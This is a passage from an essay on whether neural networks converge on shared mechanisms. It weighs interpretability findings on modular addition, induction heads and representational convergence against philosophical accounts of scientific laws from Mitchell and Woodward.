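with one term for each of five frequencies. Every term is largest when c is the right answer, and at other values of c the terms tend to cancel. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network used what people now call the clock algorithm.

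They repeated the analysis on four more seeds. All four networks fitted the same algorithm, but with other frequencies:

| Training run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each, and none appears in three. If each run's frequencies were drawn at random from the 56 available, we would expect about 2.8 such coincidences, so the overlap looks like what random choice would produce.

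Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by the same number from 1 to 112 and taking remainders modulo 113 relabels the symbols and changes the frequencies, but leaves the task exactly the same. The random starting weights do not favour any symbol, so each frequency is equally likely to be learned, much as a given head is equally likely to form at any index in a layer. The generalisation that networks trained on this task use frequency 42 would therefore be accidental if true, even if it is a law that they use a handful of frequencies.

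*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the account to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, and every member has a member that undoes it. Numbers under modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

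A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices matches combining members. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. They named this algorithm "group composition via representations". For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency, and the algorithm reduces to the clock.

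Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and found that the algorithm fitted all of them, though the choice of representations varied. Among 50 networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the most common number of representations was two, typically "sign" and "standard". Some networks used more, and none used the six-dimensional one. The researchers had expected networks to prefer simple representations, but this was only a rough tendency.

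Chughtai and colleagues used these results to distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under *strong universality*, all models trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. Under *weak universality*, the models share underlying principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. They thought their evidence supported the weak version and counted against the strong one.

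"Arbitrary" covers two different situations here. For a prime p, symmetry makes all frequencies equally probable. The representations of the reordering group differ in size and in how well they distinguish the group's members, so no symmetry makes them equally likely, and the counts over 50 seeds are estimates of the probabilities in a conditional law. From those counts, it would be reasonable to predict that a 51st seed would produce "sign" and "standard".

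### Rival algorithms

The agreement did not last. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on modular addition with p = 59 and compared an ordinary design with one whose attention was constant, so that every position always got the same weight. Both could arrange the numbers in circles. In the network with constant attention, however, the score for an answer c at one frequency was close to

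|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the length of the average of the two vectors, which the pizza algorithm would introduce. The second is the clock's formula. When only one circle was kept, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues based two tests on this difference. *Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It should be low for the pizza algorithm, whose vector shrinks when a and b are nearly opposite. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the representation of a affect the scores in the same way as small changes to the representation of b. It should be high for the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two vectors.

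| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |

The network with constant attention also failed where the pizza algorithm should fail. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b and was 32.8% overall. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention got every pair right.

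Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. As it increased, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. A developer could change the algorithm without noticing, since all the networks in this comparison answered every validation question correctly.

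Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed their test for circular representations, as did between 6% and 12% of deeper ones. This seems to count against the claim about waves, but a network can fail the test even if it contains only waves. The test required each of the four main directions of variation in a network's representation of the numbers to be an almost pure wave of a single frequency, and two circles of similar size can blend in these directions. Some of the failed representations formed looping curves like those that waves of different frequencies produce together, while others looked more like a line. They left these networks for later study, so the result shows that clean circles are far from universal but doesn't establish the same about waves.

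Networks trained on reorderings also have a rival explanation. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues analysed networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and found circuits based on cosets. A smaller group inside a larger one divides the larger group into equal-sized blocks, called cosets. For example, the 120 reorderings of five objects fall into five blocks of 24 according to which object ends up last. A network that identifies the answer's block narrows the possibilities from 120 to 24, and other ways of dividing the group can narrow them further.

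Stander and colleagues, like Chughtai and colleagues, checked their account by intervening on the networks' internal activations. The two teams experimented carefully on very similar networks but arrived at different algorithms, which is a reason for caution about what these experiments establish. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the product of the two matrices accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the largest group of units. Removing the rest did no harm, which is good evidence that the network's output depends on that 11%. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes its output, because two different algorithms can use the same intermediate quantity.

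### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that all these findings are versions of one algorithm. They trained transformers with one to four layers, with constant and with ordinary attention, as well as multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of ordinary units. They began with individual units and found that nearly all those in the first layer fit a simple formula. Before the nonlinear function, the total input to such a "simple neuron" is

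cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

The unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency k, and the constants φ and ψ shift the waves. In many of the trained networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy. The fit was worse in narrow networks, where some units had a second frequency. Fitting the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b.

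They compared the way these units work together to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave the first remainder are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Because 91 = 7 × 13 and the two factors have no common divisor other than 1, the two remainders always determine the number. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding separately modulo 7 and modulo 13.

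A wave can carry this kind of clue. With p = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it peaks at 0, 6, 12, ..., 60, which form a coset. With p = 67, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency doesn't quite repeat every six numbers. It peaks at 0, falls to 0.996 of that height at 6 and 0.98 at 12, and keeps falling slowly with further steps of six. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an *approximate coset*. Each frequency gives an imprecise clue about the answer, and the network adds up the clues until one answer stands out. This is their "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem".

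They also worked out how many clues are enough. If a network uses m frequencies picked at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough when p = 59, and nine when p = 5,900. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks trained with many values of p, both prime and composite, and the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve.

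The one clear exception was a perceptron with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of its inputs, which learns all the available frequencies, about p/2 of them. Adding a layer or making the representation trainable reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues could produce this change at will in experiments but did not know why it happens. So "networks use few frequencies" is true only under certain conditions.

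The treatment of reorderings is less secure. McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on modular addition, and they included reorderings by noting that the cosets described by Stander and colleagues are a special case of approximate cosets. This makes the two sets of findings compatible, but it does not show that the networks have the same algorithm in any sense that could have turned out false. McCracken and colleagues themselves only conjecture that universality holds across all groups.

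### Discs and tori

Several of the same researchers looked again at the difference between clock and pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They grouped the first-layer units of a network by frequency and asked what shape the whole group's activity makes as a and b vary. For simple neurons, the answer depends on the shifts φ and ψ. If the two are equal in every unit, and x and y stand for the angles of a and b, the formula becomes

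cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = cos φ (cos x + cos y) − sin φ (sin x + sin y)

Each unit in the group is a mixture of the same two quantities, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y, however many units there are. These quantities are the coordinates of the vector sum in the pizza algorithm. The table of activities therefore has rank 2, meaning that two numbers for each input pair are enough to reconstruct it, and the points fill a disc.

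If φ and ψ vary independently, each unit is a mixture of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, so the table has rank 4. The points lie on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc. The clock's representation, a single circle for a + b, cannot occur in the first layer under either condition.

The experiments covered four designs with p = 59: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two kinds of perceptron. One perceptron adds its representations of a and b at the start, and the other concatenates them, putting the two lists of numbers side by side. In the adding perceptron and both transformers, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within the group of units shown for each, so all three had discs. This was true even of two trained networks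 from Zhong and colleagues, including their example of a clock. In the concatenating perceptron, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, and it had a torus.

To see whether this holds across seeds, the researchers trained at least 703 networks and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each unit most. After adjusting for frequency, a unit with equal shifts responds most when a = b. The peaks were concentrated near the line a = b in the adding perceptron and both transformers, but spread widely in the concatenating perceptron. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, where 0 means identical, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02 to 0.04. The concatenating perceptron differed from the other designs by 0.17 to 0.29.

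This is strong evidence that ordinary attention does not usually produce a pure clock in the first layer, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same. They were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, the test from Zhong and colleagues, and the researchers' own table labels that difference very strong. Some first-layer units in the transformers with ordinary attention also carried a wave in a + b, as expected if attention did a little of the clock's multiplication.

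The researchers nevertheless count the concatenating perceptron as a case of universality, because a disc is a flattened torus and all four designs end with roughly a circle of answers. But part of this agreement was almost inevitable. If a perceptron represents its inputs as circles, the totals in its first layer are weighted sums of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, so they must form a torus or a flattened torus however the network is trained. In the adding perceptron, even the disc is guaranteed, because the network never receives the two vectors separately. The transformers with ordinary attention were the real test of universality, because attention can multiply and so could have produced something else.

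### Choosing the level of description

Much the same networks support universality or refute it, depending on how one describes them:

| What the networks might share | Do they share it? |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | Yes, since researchers select networks that solve the task |
| First-layer units that add a wave in a to a wave in b | Yes, nearly always |
| A disc in the first layer | In three designs, but not in the perceptron with concatenated inputs |
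| The same response to changes in a and in b | Varies with the strength of attention |
| The same frequencies | No, they vary with the seed |

Finding some level at which networks agree proves little, because a researcher who finds disagreement in one row can always move up until it disappears. McCracken and colleagues openly report making such a move. They first expected networks to use the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem when p has suitable factors. But networks often learned just one frequency that divides p, alongside others that do not, so they loosened the hypothesis to fit. In an appendix they describe levels of analysis as a "retrospective lens" and note that every wave-shaped unit satisfies their definition of an approximate coset. The definition doesn't limit how long the run of numbers may be. With p = 67, a wave of frequency 11 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count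 as one approximate coset.

Revising a hypothesis after seeing the data is normal in science, and the revised version may well be true, but it must rule something out and be tested on networks that played no part in the revision. The claim that units activate on approximate cosets meets these requirements poorly, because it adds almost nothing to the claim that they compute waves. The wave claim meets them much better, because a network could have memorised its examples in a table without any waves, and the formula held up across many designs and settings. The claim that the number of frequencies is logarithmic in p does better still, because it gives a definite quantity that theory connects to p and that researchers then measured over a wide range of p.

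The choice of level also depends on what one wants to predict. If a network relies on the pizza algorithm, damaging it should cause errors on nearly opposite pairs. The broader description, that the network combines blurred clues, does not predict which sums it will get wrong. Treating clock and pizza as one algorithm therefore covers more networks but loses this prediction. Both descriptions can be true, as in other cases of multiple realisation.

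Researchers can guard against choosing a convenient level by committing to one in advance. The conjecture of McCracken and colleagues could be tested this way, because most groups lie between modular addition, which has very little structure, and reorderings, which have a great deal. Fixing how long an approximate coset may be before training networks on those groups would be a serious test.

Another protection is to derive the shared structure from training itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the statistics of the training examples. In modular addition, the numbers wrap around like the months of the year. Shifting them all by the same amount leaves these statistics unchanged, so their natural components are waves. The paper shows that, to a good approximation, each frequency develops separately during training. This explains, without first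 examining any trained network, why units end up with few frequencies.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that frequencies compete within each unit. They proved for a simplified network that the winner is the one with the largest starting weights and the best-aligned shifts. This is an unusually detailed conditional law, because it links a unit's random starting state to the feature it finally learns. In their experiments with p = 23, each of the 512 units settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies.

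Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a network with only one unit need not settle on a single frequency. From some starting weights, the unit stops responding to any input and its weights freeze with their energy spread equally over all frequencies. The probability of such a start is above zero, but the proof does not establish how large it is. One unit cannot solve the task anyway, and a network with hundreds of units can work without a few of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on reorderings of five objects (S₅), and two of its 128 units were always off. A law about waves would have to describe most of the units in a wide network, because training does not force every unit into the pattern.

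## Stability, invariance and the evidence from attention heads

The claim that networks trained on modular addition compute waves has exceptions and covers only one toy task, but it is still much more useful for prediction than a true sentence about the coins in someone's pocket. If every generalisation must be either a law or an accident, we have to call both claims accidents or treat the wave claim like a law of physics. Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, proposes replacing this dichotomy with a comparison of generalisations on several scales.

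### Mitchell's scales

For Mitchell, a generalisation can be a law even if it has exceptions, provided it serves the purposes people use laws for, which are to explain, predict and intervene. She thinks philosophers took their all-or-nothing distinction from logic, where a statement is either necessary or not. But the laws of physics also depend on conditions. Galileo's law of free fall gives the acceleration of a falling body near the Earth, which would be different if the Earth had a different mass. Mitchell accepts Beatty's point that Mendel's rule depends on how evolution went, but thinks this only makes the rule less stable than Galileo's law.

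Three of her scales are especially useful for neural networks:

- *Stability* is how widely, in space and time, the conditions behind a generalisation are in place.
- *Strength* is how firmly those conditions determine the outcome, from a slight tendency to certainty.
- *Abstraction* is how much detail the generalisation leaves out.

Mitchell puts the conservation of mass-energy near the top of the stability scale and the statement about the coins in Goodman's pocket at the bottom. Her ranking does not follow the usual division between laws and accidents. She places the statement about gold spheres (in her version, spheres that occur naturally on Earth) above one of Mendel's laws, because the amount of gold in one place depends on how stars formed the elements.

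She illustrates abstraction with haemoglobin. Each molecule has thousands of atoms, and these come in so many combinations of isotopes that a person's body almost certainly contains no two identical haemoglobin molecules. Chemists can usually ignore these differences because isotopes hardly affect how a molecule reacts, but replacing hydrogen with the heavier deuterium can sometimes slow a reaction enough to matter. How much detail to leave out therefore depends on the problem.

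The less stable the conditions are, the more one has to know about a new case before applying the generalisation. For example, before applying the claim about previous-token heads to a new model, one has to check that the model uses attention and that word order matters in its training text. The claim is also fairly abstract. It leaves out the layer, the index and how the head finds the previous position, and adding these details would reduce its strength.

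### Woodward's objection

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, agrees that generalisations differ by degree but argues that Mitchell's kind of stability is not enough for explanation. Every region of space contains background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. This regularity is extremely stable, but it exists because conditions in the very early universe affected every region. Heating the radiation in one region would not change the temperature in the others, so the temperature in one region doesn't explain the temperature in another.

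*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) gives a more familiar example, in which air pressure affects both a barometer and the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure is low on 30 days out of 100, that storms follow on those days and no others, and that the barometer always shows the pressure correctly. Its reading then predicts storms perfectly. If someone instead tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to fix the needle at "low" or "high", we would expect about 50 days of each reading, with about 15 storms in each group, and the correlation would disappear.

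Nailing down the needle is an intervention. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention I on X has to meet four conditions:

1. I changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. The generalisation under test implies that this change in X will change Y.
3. If I affects Y at all, it does so only through X.
4. I does not correlate with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

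Lowering the barometer reading by lowering the air pressure violates condition 3, because pressure affects storms directly. A drug trial violates the same condition if patients recover because they know they are getting the drug. It violates condition 4 if the treated patients were healthier to begin with.

A generalisation is *invariant* if it holds under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. Holding when other things change is not enough. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would still be true if Mars were in a different position, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn the penny into a dime.

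Generalisations that pass this threshold can be more or less invariant. Hooke's law says that a spring's force is proportional to its extension, but this fails if the spring is stretched too far. If only a few springs of some special kind exist, their version of the law may be quite invariant without being stable in Mitchell's sense. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, instead uses "stability" to mean how well a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. His sense is more useful for networks, because people want to know what would happen under training regimes nobody has tried, not just how common the present ones are.

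Mitchell's notion remains useful for some predictions. People can rely on a barometer when deciding whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, if they expect the next model to resemble the last, they can rely on a correlation between two parts of the model. But that correlation may fail once a developer deliberately changes one of those parts.

Woodward's definition gives a further reason to state the candidate law as a conditional. Unlike "Language models have previous-token heads", the claim "Training on ordinary text instead of shuffled text produces previous-token heads" relates one change to another, so an experimenter can test it by intervening.

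### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Researchers have intervened mostly on the induction circuit, which consists of a previous-token head and an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the circuit with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursleys" occurs several times. The paper's models receive this name as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys".

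An attention head computes a list of numbers called a key for each position, and a list called a query for the current position. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a raw score s. The share of attention that a position receives is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all positions. As in the example of "Ada Quill", a previous-token head first records which token came before each position, so the key at the first "leys" contains the information that "urs" preceded it. When "urs" appears again, an induction head in a later layer computes its query from that token. The query matches the key at the earlier "leys", so that position gets a high raw score, and the head copies "leys" forward as a likely next token.

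Suppose there are 100 positions, and the matching one has a raw score of 8 while the others have 0. The match then receives 2,981/(2,981 + 99), or 97% of the attention. With a raw score of 2, it would receive only 7%.

The circuit needs at least two layers. It works on sequences the model has never seen, so researchers can test for it by showing the model a random sequence twice. They measure how strongly a head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The average is the head's prefix-matching score. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best heads in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

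Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a second way to perform induction in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head attends one position later. This does not require a previous-token head, so induction is another case of multiple realisation. The claim that every induction head depends on a previous-token head is therefore probably false.

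### The experiments of 2022

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed an attention head.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed neither change.

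The changes in individual predictions also fitted the mechanism. The models became better at predicting "leys" when "Dursleys" occurred again. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, a mistake that an induction head should cause.

Olsson and colleagues recognised that the two changes could still have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do. Perhaps the models learned at that point to combine information across layers, which made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. For large models, they also had only about 15 snapshots of training, so changes that happened at different times could easily seem simultaneous.

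They therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at one position with the key just before it:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Training set s to a value between 0 and 1 for each head. A head in such a model can match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. If induction is the main cause of in-context learning, one-layer models should now show the abrupt improvement and deeper models might show it sooner, and both happened. But the experiment does not clearly meet Woodward's condition 3, because smeared keys could also help a model use its context in other ways.

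Removing heads from trained models was a cleaner intervention. In small models that consisted only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. In small models that also had ordinary units, removing them reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main cause. They did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rested on correlation and on extrapolation from small models, and they called the evidence preliminary.

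### Changing the training text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, intervened on the data instead. They generated artificial texts and controlled two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have occurred earlier in the same text, followed by a token other than themselves. *Reliability* is how often that same token follows again.

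Sixty two-layer models were trained on text with different combinations of frequency and reliability. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or more, but not when it was 0.1 or 0.2. With a reliability of 0.1, they did not form at any frequency. Text with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3 has as many repeated pairs as text with frequency 0.3 and reliability 0.1 (3% of tokens complete such a pair in both cases), but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense if training favours induction heads because copying improves prediction, since a head that copies would usually be wrong when reliability is low.

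Repetition was not sufficient either. In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated some texts in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from the repetitions they imposed. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, no head in models trained on these texts had a high prefix-matching score, although other measures showed some copying.

These experiments support an invariant generalisation, because whether the heads appeared depended on how the researchers changed the repetitions. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who could speed up, delay or prevent induction in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much each token counted in training.

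Aoyama and colleagues also found a formula for when induction heads begin to form in models trained on natural text:

U = 574,000 / (B⁰·³⁷ × C⁰·⁶²)

U is the number of updates, B is the number of text sequences in each update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The formula leaves out model size because size had no significant effect across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Six settings were repeated with three seeds each, and the seeds gave similar results within each setting.

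The formula's predicted number of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 with the number observed. The correlation is this high partly because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so both figures rise with B or C even if the formula predicts U poorly. The formula also assumes a text with enough repetition. Induction heads did not form with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

### In-context learning without many induction heads

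The link between induction heads and in-context learning in general has held up less well. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model in the same way as the corresponding Pythia model, except that they excluded from the loss any tokens that an induction head could have predicted by copying. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. The model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained model.

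They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying. For example, a model has to continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". In some tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so Şahin and colleagues also ran a version that excluded such examples.

| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
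| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy when no example contains the answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The accuracies are low, but in-context learning of this kind clearly survived without most of the induction heads. It also appeared at about the same point in training in both models. Two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Leaving out a third of the data could have affected the model in other ways, which would violate Woodward's condition 3. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model for 5,000 steps while leaving out the same number of tokens at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model whose training left out the copyable tokens. The drop therefore depended on which tokens were left out, not just how many.

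Even with this control, a model that gains nothing from copying during training may get better at other tasks for reasons unrelated to induction heads, such as being less inclined to repeat an answer from the examples. We can conclude that these abilities can develop without the usual burst of induction heads, but not that induction heads contribute nothing to them in an ordinary model.

The experiment also helps to explain why, in the 2022 results, in-context learning improved abruptly as induction heads formed. Comparing losses at the 500th and 50th tokens mostly measures copying, because ordinary text is repetitive. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only for tokens that copying could not predict, even the ordinary model showed no abrupt improvement. Induction heads seem to cause the jump in copying, but the generalisation that models become good at in-context tasks when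 induction heads form did not hold under an intervention that suppressed those heads.

Other components seem to perform some of the functions once attributed to induction heads. Şahin and colleagues cite a finding by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that "function vector" heads, which help a model carry out a task demonstrated by examples, matter more for such tasks than induction heads do. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or phrases and helps with word-level translation. When they removed the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it word for word.

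Even copying depends on more than one head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the best induction head reduced copying significantly in three small models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the block of ordinary units in the same layer had an effect at least as large. Redundancy may explain the weak results. Olsson and colleagues had already warned that removing one head can understate its importance if another does a similar job.

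Previous-token heads probably depend less on repetition than induction heads do. Şahin and colleagues point out that models can also use previous-token heads for other purposes, such as assembling multi-token words. They also found signs that the random starting weights partly determine which heads later become induction heads. When they inserted the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but the heads that responded most were also among the best induction heads at the end of training.

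### Nine seeds and four sizes

Trott ran the most direct test of whether previous-token heads recur. He used the PolyPythias, a set of repeated training runs of the smaller Pythia models (van der Wal et al., 2025). He took nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and examined each of the 36 networks at 16 checkpoints during training. All came from the same family of architectures and were trained on the same dataset of about 300 billion tokens.

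At every checkpoint, Trott ran the networks on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to its predecessor:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. If the shares in a sentence of four tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, then R is 0.8. Trott then tracked the highest R in each network through training.

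In all four network sizes, the highest value rose sharply at around 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all the networks accounted for 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes.

The regularity is real, but the correlations make it look more exact than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The checkpoints are also far apart near the rise, so they show only roughly when it happens. Nine seeds is also a small sample. At the smallest size, such heads formed in all nine runs, but this would happen about 5% of the time even if the true probability of their forming in a run were only 72%.

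Position varied much more. In the smallest models, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott compares this with work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that results can split into two groups across seeds. He suggests that training may have more than one "attractor", or stable outcome, for these heads. When outcomes split like this, an average is misleading, because a mean such as layer 3.5 describes none of the networks. A conditional law would have to give a probability for each layer.

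Larger models formed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and their attention to the previous token rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size on induction heads, so the two components of one circuit may respond differently to scale. The timings are also hard to reconcile. For Pythia, whose updates contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, their formula puts the onset of induction heads at about 390 updates, well before step 1,000, although the usual induction circuit cannot work until a previous-token head has formed. Different definitions of onset may explain this, since Aoyama and colleagues date induction heads from the very start of the rise.

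Trott measured only where heads attend and did not remove any of them. The study therefore shows that a pattern of attention recurs across seeds and sizes, but not that it has the same causal role in each network. He also used the same training data throughout, so the result gives little evidence of how the heads would respond to a different kind of text.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had earlier followed several larger circuits through the training of Pythia models. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuits in larger models had more components and were generally more stable, though some changed considerably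 even late in training.

In Mitchell's terms, the claim about the algorithm is more abstract and more stable than a claim about its components. However, it is less useful for editing a particular model, because a developer can know that a new model probably has this algorithm without knowing which heads to change.

### Induction without attention

A previous-token head can exist only in a network with attention. Mamba is a language model design that keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, instead of attending to earlier positions. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues nevertheless found induction circuits in Mamba that were similar in structure to those in transformers. One difference was that Mamba writes information about a token into its state at the next position, a pattern they called "off-by-one".

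The claim about previous-token heads does not apply to Mamba, which has no attention heads. A more abstract claim covers both transformers and Mamba: language models link each token to the one before it and use this link to continue repeated sequences. There is reason to expect this claim to hold more widely, because text contains repeated sequences and any network that can continue them will predict text better. But Mamba is only one additional architecture, and evidence from it does not show how often such circuits form across seeds.

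None of these studies varied seed, size, data and architecture together, so their results could still depend on particular combinations. In the table, "well" and "partly" show how thoroughly researchers varied each factor, and a dash means the finding does not depend on varying it.

| Finding | Seed | Size | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads form near step 1,000 (Trott) | Well: nine per size | Partly: 14 to 410 million parameters | — | — |
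| Induction heads form as copying improves (Olsson and colleagues) | — | Well: up to 13 billion parameters | Partly: a second dataset for small models | Partly: number of layers, smeared keys |
| Reliable repetition produces induction heads (Aoyama and colleagues) | — | — | Well: 60 combinations of frequency and reliability | — |
| Batch and sequence size predict when induction heads form (Aoyama and colleagues) | Partly: three, in six settings | Well: 50 million to 7 billion parameters | — | Partly: GPT-2 and Pythia designs |
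| Non-copying tasks survive with few induction heads (Şahin and colleagues) | Partly: three | Partly: 1 and 2.8 billion parameters | Well: copyable tokens left out of the loss | — |
| A circuit's algorithm persists while its components change (Tigges and colleagues) | — | Partly: several Pythia sizes | — | — |
| Induction circuits form without attention (Wang, Ge and colleagues) | — | — | — | Partly: transformers and Mamba |

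## Do large models converge on the same representations?

An induction circuit is a small part of a model that researchers know how to recognise. The claim that more capable models represent inputs more alike is much broader, because it covers whole layers of models that may have no components in common, such as a text model and an image model. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever their objectives and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of the things outside. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows of the events that people write about and photograph.

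Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Each task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. A larger model can compute more functions, so it is more likely to get close to the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, which should stop a large model from using its extra capacity for needlessly elaborate ones.

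These arguments work only if good representations resemble one another. Adding tasks can greatly reduce the number of possible solutions and still leave two very different ones, much as the clock and pizza algorithms both solve modular addition. The argument from capacity also assumes a single best representation.

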